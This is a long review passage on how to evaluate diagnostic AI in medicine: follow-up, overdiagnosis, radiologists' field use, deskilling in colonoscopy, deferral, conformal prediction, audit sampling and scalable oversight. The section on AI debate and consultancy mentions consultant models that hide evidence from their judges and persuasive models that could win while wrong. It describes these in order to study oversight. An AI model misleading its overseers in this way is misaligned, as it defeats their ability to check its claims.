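Follow-up has to last at least as long as the time that might pass between an AI flag and a diagnosis. Half of REDMOD's correct flags came more than 475 days before the diagnosis. If researchers had stopped following patients a year after the flag, they would have counted more than half of the correct flags as false alarms. AI-PACED's three years of record checks should avoid most of this error, but its last planned scan is at 12 months. A tumour that becomes visible at 18 months would go unnoticed until it caused symptoms or the patient had a scan for some other reason.

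In ScreenTrustMRI, 24 women had a possible abnormality on MRI but no biopsy, usually because the radiologists could not find the spot again with ultrasound. Salim and colleagues count these cases as incomplete rather than benign, and planned to repeat the MRI after 6, 12 and 24 months. They do not plan repeat scans for women whose MRI was clear, although one of the three models behind the AI score predicts cancer over five years. A woman with a high score from that model could have a clear MRI, remain well for the trial's 27 months and still be diagnosed with cancer in the fourth year, as the model predicted.

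Following everyone for longer also burdens people who don't have cancer. In the first column of the pancreas table, giving each flagged person two more CT scans would mean about 3,700 scans of people without cancer, each involving radiation, an injection of contrast dye and perhaps months of worry. Some of these scans would show harmless cysts or spots that lead to more tests. A doctor can limit this burden by updating the chance of disease after each negative result and stopping once it falls below the threshold for action. This requires an estimate of how quickly the chance falls, which only the kind of follow-up study described above can provide.

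For rare diseases, the result of the second test can change while the patient's data stay the same, because a variant of unknown importance may become an accepted cause of disease when other laboratories report similar patients. The model in the Boston study linked one patient's vitiligo, a loss of skin colour, to a small deletion in a gene called *S1PR1*. Nobody has confirmed the link, but it is easy to keep on file and check again in a few years, since the patient does not need another scan or biopsy.

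#### Diseases that would never have mattered

A positive second test can also mislead by confirming a disease that would never have harmed the patient, which is called overdiagnosis. A biopsy cannot reveal overdiagnosis because the cells are cancerous, and the patient may have surgery for a tumour that would have stayed small for the rest of her life. The risk grows as AI and more sensitive scans find disease earlier.

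Overdiagnosis can be detected only by comparing groups over many years. Suppose researchers divide 2,000 women with high AI scores into two equal groups and offer MRI to one. MRI finds 64 cancers in that group, and another 16 are diagnosed over the next ten years, making 80. In the other group, 70 are diagnosed in the same period. The extra ten cancers in the MRI group would probably never have caused symptoms, so about one in six of the cancers that MRI found was overdiagnosed.

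ScreenTrustMRI has the control group needed for this calculation, but 27 months is too short. If the control group has fewer cancers by then, the missing ones may be harmless or may not have appeared yet. The 36 cancers found so far don't look mostly harmless, because in 30 of the 35 women who had been operated on, the tumour had begun to invade the surrounding tissue. However, invasive tumours can also grow too slowly to cause harm.

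Overdiagnosis takes a different form in the heart trials because the diagnosis depends on a cut-off. By EAGLE's definition, a patient whose heart expels 49% of its blood at each beat has a weak heart and one at 51% does not, although their outlook is probably much the same. If many of the extra diagnoses were just below the cut-off, the alerts may have done less good than the number of diagnoses suggests. Pancreatic cancer is usually fatal, so overdiagnosis is a smaller worry there than the risk that surgeons will operate on a healthy pancreas because of a score that no second test could confirm.

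## Field studies of hospitals and clinics that use AI

Clinicians in a trial work under a protocol. In EAGLE, for example, they received reminders if they did not act on a flag. In everyday practice, a clinician's response to a flag may go unnoticed, and the clinician may have many other patients to see that day. To learn how clinicians use AI under these conditions, researchers have to observe hospitals that already use it.

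A field study can cover months of work with real patients. But hospitals don't adopt AI at random, and other things change at the same time, so it's hard to tell what the AI caused. Researchers may also never learn whether a finding was right, because hospitals usually test only the patients whom doctors already suspect of having a disease.

### Radiologists who disagree with their tools

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) examines what professionals do with a tool that gives no reasons. The researchers watched 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital for more than 500 hours over ten months. Chest radiologists there used AI to find lung nodules on CT scans, and breast radiologists used it to find suspicious areas on mammograms. Pediatric radiologists had a tool that estimated the maturity of a child's bones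 from a hand X-ray.

All three tools were neural networks with good published accuracy. In every department, radiologists judged the case first and then looked at the AI's result, which differed from their own judgement more often than not. Only the chest radiologists regularly incorporated the AI's result into their final judgement.

When the tool marked a spot that a chest radiologist had not, the radiologist zoomed in, changed the contrast, compared earlier scans and scrolled through the neighbouring slices to see whether the spot continued, as a blood vessel does, or ended abruptly, as a nodule does. One radiologist, given three unexpected marks, rejected one and added the other two to his findings. Lebovitz and colleagues call this interrogating the AI, but the radiologists learned nothing about how the tool had produced its marks. They re-examined the patient's lung, which a CT scan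 shows in detail.

The breast radiologists each saw more than 100 patients a day and spent under three minutes on a case. They usually glanced at an unexpected mark from the AI tool and dismissed it as a false alarm, because they had seen years of marks on scars and harmless calcium deposits. They also ignored the tool when it left a worrying spot unmarked, because they would not cancel a biopsy for that reason.

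This may have been a reasonable use of their time. Suppose a tool marks something harmless on 40 of every 100 mammograms, and marks a cancer the radiologist has overlooked on one in 1,000. The radiologist would have to examine 400 harmless marks for each overlooked cancer, which would take more than three hours at 30 seconds a mark. Someone who reads 100 mammograms a day would find one such cancer about every ten working days.

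The children's radiologists compared each X-ray with an atlas that has one picture for each year of age. Their tool gave answers such as 11 years and 8 months, which was more precise than they could justify themselves. When they disagreed with it, they could only look again at the same X-ray and atlas, and they rarely changed their minds. The underlying software could have produced saliency maps, but the hospital had not installed that feature.

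In published tests, the bone-age tool had agreed with radiologists in over 95% of cases, but at this hospital its estimate roughly matched theirs in only about a third. Both figures can be correct because the published tests measured only agreement on whether a child's bone age was normal, and two estimates can differ by many months while both fall in the normal range.

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three reasons why the chest radiologists behaved differently. Their tool helped with something they knew they often missed, they had more time for each case, and CT scans let them examine a mark in several ways. A study of three departments cannot show which reason mattered most. A radiologist who examines every mark carefully can still report a false nodule, and the researchers did not have full information on what later happened to the patients, so the study also cannot show that the chest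 radiologists' diagnoses improved.

If no specialist could see the finding, even the chest radiologists would look again and learn nothing new, as their colleagues did with the hand X-ray. In principle, they could rely on the tool's track record instead. The hospital's head of AI research expected this, telling the researchers that users need no explanations if a tool performs well. But all three tools had good published results, and the radiologists did not rely on any of them for that reason alone. Results from the hospital's own patients might have persuaded them more.

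### A shadow test of an aneurysm detector

A hospital can test an AI tool before anyone relies on it. Russo's *AI catches aneurysms hiding in brain scans* reports that researchers at Northwell Health, a large American hospital network, ran Aidoc's aneurysm detector in shadow mode on 3,856 CT scans of the brain's arteries. When the AI and the radiologist's report disagreed, neuroradiologists decided which was right.

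The AI flagged 101 findings that were missing from the radiologists' reports. The specialists confirmed 55 and rejected 46. The AI missed 30 aneurysms that radiologists had found. The other counts in the table follow from the percentages Russo gives.

| Who reported it | Counted as an aneurysm | Counted as a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| AI and radiologist | 110 | 0 |
| AI only | 55 | 46 |
| Radiologist only | 30 | 11 |

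The AI found 165 of 195 known aneurysms (84.6%), and the radiologists found 140 (71.8%). Adding the 55 that only the AI found to the radiologists' 140 would raise the number detected by 39%.

The specialists had to settle 142 disagreements, fewer than 4% of the scans. A hospital that used the tool would have about 26 extra findings to check for every 1,000 scans and need 1.8 expert reviews for each additional aneurysm found. This is far less work than having a second radiologist read every scan.

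The number of reviews needed to find each aneurysm varied with the type of patient. Among people already in hospital, 18 of the 25 extra findings were real, or 1.4 reviews per aneurysm. Among outpatients, four were real and more than four were false, so each aneurysm took more than two reviews. A Northwell official suggests that scans from wards and emergency departments are more complex and give the software more chances to help. Aneurysms may also have been rarer among outpatients, which would lower the share of correct flags even if the tool worked equally well.

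The hospital would get the full 39% gain only if radiologists accepted all 55 real findings, and they would also have to reject the 46 false ones to avoid extra false alarms. Shadow mode cannot test whether they would do so, because the radiologists never see the findings. They might dismiss nearly all of them, as the breast radiologists did, or accept too many, as inexperienced readers did in the experiment with false aneurysm marks.

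The sensitivities are also too high, because nobody reviewed the roughly 3,600 scans on which neither the AI nor the radiologist reported an aneurysm. The AI found 110 of the 140 aneurysms that radiologists had reported, or 79%. If the 55 extra aneurysms it found were also 79% of the ones radiologists missed, then radiologists missed 70, and the AI missed 15 of those too. The AI's sensitivity would then be 79% and the radiologists' 67%. The number missed by both is probably higher than 15, since an aneurysm that is hard for one to find is likely to be hard for the other.

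The study's reference standard was the judgment of the specialists who settled the disagreements, and they looked at the same scans. All 55 confirmed aneurysms were therefore visible to an expert who looked in the right place. If the AI had picked up a change in an artery that no neuroradiologist can see, the study would have counted it among the 46 false alarms. Researchers could confirm such a finding only by following those patients for years or giving them a more sensitive test. Knowing which findings came from the AI could also have biased the specialists, and Russo does not say whether they knew.

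*AI safety net catches missed liver tumors* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a trial in which doctors did see the AI's findings. The program, LiON, served as an extra reader of liver CT scans for 10,333 patients in routine care. It led doctors to 51 lesions they had overlooked, and they amended 37 reports. Fifteen of the lesions were malignant, or about one for every 690 patients. The trial had no comparison group, so it cannot show how many of the 15 cancers doctors would soon have found anyway. Yesil also points out that the trial could not measure how much false alarms strained radiologists over time.

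### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Regular use of AI may also change how well clinicians work without it. Colonoscopists pass a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspected growths on the live video. A colonoscopist's detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of colonoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

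*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared detection rates at four Polish clinics in the three months before and the three months after they introduced AI. Once the clinics had the AI, the date determined whether it was switched on, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers excluded the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the AI was introduced, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

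| Period | Colonoscopies | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors who get used to the AI's help become less focused and less motivated when it is off. In both periods, doctors found about six advanced adenomas, the ones closest to becoming cancer, per 100 colonoscopies.

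The main objection is that the clinics also became much busier. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics had room to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), says the extra work could explain the fall. The patients' median age also dropped from 62 to 59, and adenomas are much less common in younger people. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age, but only by dividing patients into those under 60 and the rest. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the season may have played a part.

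The results of the examinations with AI fit both of these explanations. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised detection rates by 8.1 points. If nothing else had changed, the rate with AI should have been about 36%, but it was only 25.3%. The patients or the workload may have lowered detection in every examination, or the doctors may have become less attentive and the AI only partly made up for it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because doctors in those trials may also have done worse than usual when the AI was off.

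Another possible explanation is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Consistent with this, rates fell most at the clinics where they had been highest. But regression to the mean should also have raised the lowest rates, and rates fell at all four clinics.

The decline was very uneven among the doctors. The five women's combined detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. If every group had kept its earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, and the five women examined roughly two thirds of those patients. The result therefore depends heavily on a few people, and how far it applies to other doctors is unclear.

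Researchers could have separated the effect of AI from that of the screening suspension with a control group of similar clinics that lost their screening patients at the same time but had no AI. Without one, loss of skill is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation for the Polish result.

### What remains when the AI is off

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The less experienced doctors had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the study. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

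| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

A change in which doctors did the examinations could explain why the less experienced group seems to have kept more than half of its gain, so this is not good evidence that the AI taught them anything. The three doctors with the lowest rates did 44% of the group's examinations in the first phase and only 12% in the last. If each doctor had kept their original rate, this change alone would have raised the group's figure to 35.8%, almost exactly what it was. Pedersen and colleagues' own analysis, which allows for differences between doctors, also found no lasting gain. The mix of doctors does not fully explain the improvement while the AI was on, since it would have produced only 32.5% in that phase.

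The experienced doctors showed no clear loss of skill, but the margin of error allows for a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish decline. The study also left out polyps under 5 mm, which inattentive doctors might be most likely to miss.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If doctors become less attentive because they expect help, their attention might recover once the help is gone. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it.

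*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) reports more encouraging results on learning at a Japanese hospital, which put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. Doctors worked in both kinds of room. The researchers compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to the same number examined without it. Adenoma detection without AI did not decline over time. It improved faster than before among doctors who started with good detection rates, but doctors with low rates showed no significant change.

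*Reply to Henry and East* (2026) suggests that the better doctors may have carried over skills from the examinations with AI. They may also have improved through three years of practice, and the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The two groups of patients also differed. Doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the group without AI and 16 in the group with it. The reply argues that these cancers were too large for AI to have made a difference, and attributes the gap to chance or to unrecorded differences between the patients. Such differences could also affect the detection rates.

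The reply also cites a retrospective study by Orzeszko and colleagues, which reports that trainees who used AI early in their training performed better colonoscopies later. Together, the results do not settle whether regular use of AI improves or weakens a doctor's unaided skill.

Colonoscopy ought to be a good setting for learning from AI, because the doctor can look at a polyp the system marks, remove it and read the laboratory's report a few days later. When AI flags an ECG that looks normal, the cardiologist cannot see the sign it detected and so cannot learn to spot it, however many ECGs are flagged. The cardiologist has no skill at spotting that sign to lose, but could still become less careful about visible signs.

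### Findings that nobody asked for

The Northwell detector looked for one condition and produced about 55 alerts per 1,000 scans, around half of them for findings the radiologist had already reported. Newer programs look for many conditions at once. Penn Medicine's *AI model can uncover unseen health issues in CT scans* (2026) describes Percival, a model trained on about 400,000 CT scans from roughly 50,000 patients. It can run in the background and look for diseases unrelated to the reason for the scan. It picked up traces of chronic kidney disease and atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), and its developers say it can also help predict serious heart and liver complications.

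Percival is not yet in clinical use, so its effect on doctors' workload is still unknown. Its developers hope to test it early in 2027. The aneurysm study gives some idea of what to expect, since its detector raised a false alarm on 46 of the 3,661 scans without a known aneurysm, a specificity of 98.7%.

A hospital might use a program to check 200 CT scans a day for 50 conditions, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99% for each. In this example, each condition is present but unrecognised in one patient in 500.

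| Flags per day | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 200 × 50 × 0.002 × 0.80 | 16 |
| False | 200 × 50 × 0.998 × 0.01 | 100 |

Each condition produces only two or three flags a day, but together they produce 116. If doctors can follow up 40 a day and choose them at random, they will make five or six of the 16 possible diagnoses, and the backlog will grow by 76 flags a day.

The amount of work also depends on the second test. A doctor can check a flag for kidney disease with a quick, cheap blood test. But Percival also screens for pancreatic cancer, and a flag for that could be as hard to resolve as one from REDMOD.

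Clinicians fail to follow up many flags even when they have only one condition to think about. In EAGLE, half of the flagged patients had no echocardiogram, despite the reminders. Hospitals can count how often clinicians override an alert, but the count is hard to interpret. Suppose clinicians at two hospitals each receive the 116 daily flags and ignore 100 of them. At the first, they ignore exactly the 100 false ones and make all 16 diagnoses. At the second, they ignore 100 at random and make about two. Both hospitals have an override rate of 86%. Telling them apart would require testing patients whose flags clinicians ignored.

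## Methods for reviewing more, or harder, findings than experts can judge

A hospital that receives 116 flags a day and has time to follow up 40 will make more diagnoses if it chooses the 40 well. Several methods can help it choose, but only if its specialists can judge the cases they receive. Most ideas for reviewing findings that no specialist can judge come from research on supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors.

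### Choosing between the model and the clinician

In deferral, a program decides for each case whether to use the model's answer or ask a clinician. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a deferral program that works with diagnostic models the hospital cannot open or retrain. CoDoC learns from past cases, and for each one it needs the model's score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis from a biopsy or laboratory test.

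From these cases, CoDoC estimates how often the model and the clinicians are wrong at each score. If w is the number of false alarms that are as bad as one missed cancer, then among past patients with similar scores

clinicians' advantage = w × (model's misses − clinicians' misses) + (model's false alarms − clinicians' false alarms)

CoDoC defers to the clinicians at scores where this is positive. The table below uses invented data for 10,000 mammograms, 100 of them from women with cancer. The model recalls women who score 50 or more, and w is 20.

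| Model's score | Mammograms | Missed: model / clinicians | False alarms: model / clinicians | Clinicians' advantage | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 8,500 | 5 / 4 | 0 / 200 | −180 | Model |
| 30–49 | 900 | 20 / 8 | 0 / 60 | 180 | Clinicians |
| 50–79 | 540 | 0 / 6 | 515 / 80 | 315 | Clinicians |
| 80–100 | 60 | 0 / 5 | 10 / 4 | −94 | Model |

The model alone would miss 25 cancers and raise 525 false alarms, while the clinicians would miss 23 and raise 344. Together they would miss 19 and raise 150, and the clinicians would read only 1,440 mammograms. Real archives contain few cancers, which makes counts in narrow bands of scores unreliable, so CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores.

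Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on stored mammograms from 25,856 women in England, where two radiologists read each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Usual double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to raise fewer false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

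With the last setting, CoDoC found about as many cancers as double reading and cut the number of readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. Among 10,000 such women, about 160 of whom would have cancer, the setting that finds more cancers would find five more and raise nearly 100 more false alarms. The researchers still treated its specificity as no worse than the radiologists' because they allowed for a drop of up to five percentage points.

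CoDoC cannot help if the clinicians have nothing to add. Dvijotham and colleagues also tried it with five commercial programs that look for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from Bangladesh. CoDoC improved on three of the programs. For the two most accurate, even a version that the researchers fitted directly to the test cases gained almost nothing. The same would happen with a finding that no clinician can see. The model would have done better than the clinicians on past cases at nearly every score, so CoDoC would stop referring cases to them.

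### What clinicians do with a deferred case

Dvijotham and colleagues calculated CoDoC's results from opinions radiologists had already given in ordinary practice. This assumes that radiologists would judge a case the same way if they knew a model had passed it to them.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 American clinicians, using cases of acute breathing failure like those in the group's earlier experiment. An AI gave a separate prediction for each of the three possible causes. For some clinicians, it hid its wrong predictions and a few right ones, and displayed a message that it was deferring to them. The table covers only the predictions hidden from this group.

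| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI's prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI's prediction hidden | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed about 11 percentage points more of the needed ones than they did without AI. When the AI showed no prediction for a disease, they may have taken that as a sign that the patient did not have it, although everyone had to confirm beforehand that it was not one. CoDoC shows no predictions at all for a deferred case, so clinicians could not make quite the same mistake. They might still infer something from the deferral, and only a trial with live cases would show what.

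A deferral program could also decide when to show clinicians the AI's advice. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested this on 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, the radiologists alone 91.9%, and the radiologists with AI 92.3%. A program that chose between the AI and an unaided radiologist did no better, at 92.0%. When the program could also choose a radiologist with AI advice, it was right 97.5% of the time and sent 38% of the decisions to radiologists.

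One of the programs that reached 97.5% used only which of 14 conditions was in question, not the image, so a hospital could follow its rule from a printed list. The result needs repeating, because a gain of more than five points is surprising from an option that is only slightly better on average. The researchers also compared 40 versions of the program on a small set of images, and they pooled the opinions of several radiologists into one, which hides differences between them.

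### Sets of possible diagnoses

Conformal prediction is another way to find the cases that need a clinician's attention. It returns a set of diagnoses that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026) describes the common version, which needs patients with known diagnoses whom the model did not train on.

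Suppose there are 99 such patients. For each, the developer calculates a surprise score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. The developer sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th as the cut-off, q. For a new patient, the set is

all diagnoses y for which 1 − p(y) ≤ q

where p(y) is the model's probability for diagnosis y. If q is 0.85, the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. A patient with probabilities of 55% for pneumonia, 30% for heart failure and 10% for chronic lung disease gets a set of two, and a clinician has to decide between them. A patient with only one diagnosis in the set might need just a quick check.

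The method works even if the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated. If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, the new patient's surprise score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined order. The score therefore falls within the first 90 places at least 90% of the time, and when it does, the set contains the true diagnosis.

That rate is an average over all patients. If 5% of patients have a disease, a program that answers "healthy" for everyone is right 95% of the time, which is above the target, but misses every ill person. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that the guarantee did not hold for individual diagnoses, and *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns of the same problem for subgroups of patients. Developers can set a separate cut-off for each group, but they then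 need enough confirmed cases in every group.

The guarantee also fails if the new patients differ from the earlier ones. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models for chronic kidney disease on patients from a second database. The sets were meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time but did so only 22% to 25% of the time. Two of the models gave a single answer for at least 99% of these patients, so a clinician who took a single answer as certain would usually have been misled. The guarantee can also fail if diseases become more or less common, even if the images look the same.

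*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that good results before conditions change give little assurance of good results afterwards. In its COVID-19 data, the prediction sets contained the right answer 84% to nearly 100% of the time before the change and 12% to 100% afterwards. A hospital would notice such a fall only if it kept confirming some of the diagnoses.

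### One reader or two

The strongest evidence on rationing specialists' time comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden with nearly 106,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists also used the software to help detect cancers.

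*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. The table also includes the number of cancers found at screening, taken from the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

| | Double reading | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
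| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI reduced the number of readings by 44%. If every woman in the control group had two readings, those in the AI group averaged about 1.1, so roughly one in nine had a second reader.

The trial mainly tested whether saving this work would lead to more interval cancers, which are cancers that appear between screenings. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This narrowly rules out a 20% increase but doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

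The rise in sensitivity is harder to interpret. With AI, screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer appeared later as interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably have stayed hidden for at least two years without AI. Even if interval cancers had not fallen at all, sensitivity would still have risen to 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76), or 78%. Finding the extra cancers early may save lives, or some may be overdiagnosed. The position paper favours the first explanation because most of them were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, but slow-growing cancers can also fit that description.

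AJMC (2026), a medical news outlet, notes that the trial covered one country and one round of screening, and that the results might have been different with less experienced radiologists. The trial also combined two uses of AI, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from choosing who needed a second reader and how much from helping radiologists detect cancers.

A high score is also a poor guide to the cancers that screening misses. In Norwegian screening records, the version of the software that appears to match MASAI's assigned a score of 10 in 87% of the cancers radiologists had found but in only 45% of interval cancers. A newer version raised the first figure to 94% and left the second unchanged. Under MASAI's rule, only one radiologist would have read the mammograms for more than half of those interval cancers. But at least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial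 does not show what would happen if a model cleared some women without a radiologist.

### Checking a random sample

If a model clears patients alone, someone has to find out how often it is wrong. Reviewers could check the cases that look most doubtful. *AI clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* (2023) tries to predict where radiologists will disagree with a chest X-ray program. They disagreed in 6.5% of cases on average. Choosing cases this way should uncover more errors per hour of review, but estimating the error rate among the remaining cases still requires a random sample.

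If the model is wrong in a share e of the unreviewed cases, the chance that n randomly chosen cases include at least one error is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error when the error rate is 1%, reviewers need to check ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) cases, which rounds up to 299. If they find no errors, the hospital can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%.

Finding one error is less informative, because a sample of 299 would contain at least one error 26% of the time even if the true error rate were only 0.1%. To estimate an error rate of about 1% to within half a percentage point, the hospital would need to check about 1,500 cases. It would also need separate samples for groups in which the model might do worse, such as patients with pacemakers.

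Screening needs far larger samples because missed cancers are rare. In the invented CoDoC table, the model wrongly clears five of 8,500 women, or 0.06%. At that rate, reviewers would have to check about 5,100 mammograms for a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

These figures hold only if reviewers recognise every error they see. If they recognise only half, they need 598 cases instead of 299. If they recognise none, as with unseen findings, no sample is large enough, and auditors have to use a confirmatory test or later outcomes instead. In the invented ECG example, eight of the 872 patients the model did not flag were missed cases, just under 1%. A hospital would have to give about 325 unflagged patients an echocardiogram for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

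### Two models and a less informed judge

A reviewer who cannot judge a finding alone might be able to judge an argument about it. Scalable oversight is the study of how people, or weaker AI systems, can supervise an AI that knows more than they do. In debate, one of the main proposals, two models argue for opposing answers and a less informed judge decides between them. Proponents hope that when a model argues for a false answer, its opponent will expose the mistakes.

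Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one model. A clinician reading an AI's report is in roughly the same position as that judge. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites evidence that judges agree more often with stronger consultants, which makes the judges less accurate when the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), when people play the consultant, many of the judges' errors occur because the consultant hides the relevant evidence.

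*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on programming problems and logic puzzles, whose answers a computer can check. One copy of a strong model proposed an answer and argued for it. Another copy, the critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. The table compares debate with consultancy, using a score from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones.

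| Task | Strong model | Judge | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The two smallest changes could be due to chance. The first gain also depended on the wording of the instructions, and fell to 7.3 points with a simpler version. Where debate helped, it was mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. For example, a critic could give an input on which a proposed computer program would fail.

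Elasky and colleagues hypothesize that debate helps under two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says instead of just repeating it. Neither condition held in the two pairs that gained nothing. The hypothesis fits the results, but they cover only five pairs.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. A single written critique may be enough, and it takes less work than a full debate. Earlier studies that Elasky and colleagues cite found that critiques by AI models helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code. But the critics sometimes invented problems, so people still had to check the critiques.

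The judge's ability also matters. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement together instead of arguing against each other. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3% on average but made two stronger judges' results slightly worse. Results with AI judges may not apply to people, because debate led humans to correct their judgments but did not do the same for weaker AI models (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*).

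### Whether a clinician could judge the debate

Some of this research deals with medical questions, but only ones expressed in words. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19, such as how it spreads, after hearing from one AI or from two that disagreed. The AIs could cite evidence from scientific articles that the judges could not read. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), 20 primary care doctors reviewed consultations by an AI or a clinician and decided whether to send the patient the proposed message. Neither study had reviewers judge a signal that only a model can detect.

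Suppose two models disagree about an ECG that looks normal to every cardiologist, one arguing that the heart is weak and the other that it is healthy. Either can point to a stretch of the recording, but the cardiologist judging them sees nothing unusual there. Elasky and colleagues' first condition may well hold, because a second model could be much better than the cardiologist at reading this ECG. Their second condition cannot hold, because the cardiologist has no way to check either model's claims about it, so the more persuasive model might win even if it is wrong.

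Debate could help once people have described the sign. If a model mistook nerve cells beside fat for tumour cells, as happened in some of the published examples, a critic could point out the error and a pathologist could check it under the microscope. Debate also suits genetic diagnoses, because a specialist can inspect the readings that a model cites as evidence for a missing piece of a chromosome.

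When clinicians cannot see a finding, a critic might do better to argue about the model than about the patient. For example, it could claim that the model flags ECGs from one old machine far more often than those from other machines, even among patients with normal echocardiograms. A hospital could check that claim against its records even if no one could see the sign. No study here has tried this with clinicians, and a critic trained on the same archive as the model might rely on the same shortcut and miss the problem.

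### Learning from a weaker teacher

Weak-to-strong training deals with the labels a model learns from. If people cannot label the hardest cases correctly, a strong model has to learn from labels that are partly wrong. Researchers study this by letting a small model play the part of the human teacher. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the usual experiment. Researchers train the small model on correct labels, use its answers to train a larger model, and train another copy of the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could have done. They then calculate

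share of the gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where the student is the large model that learned from the small one, and the ceiling is the copy that learned from correct labels. A score of 0 means that the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means that the teacher's errors did no lasting harm.

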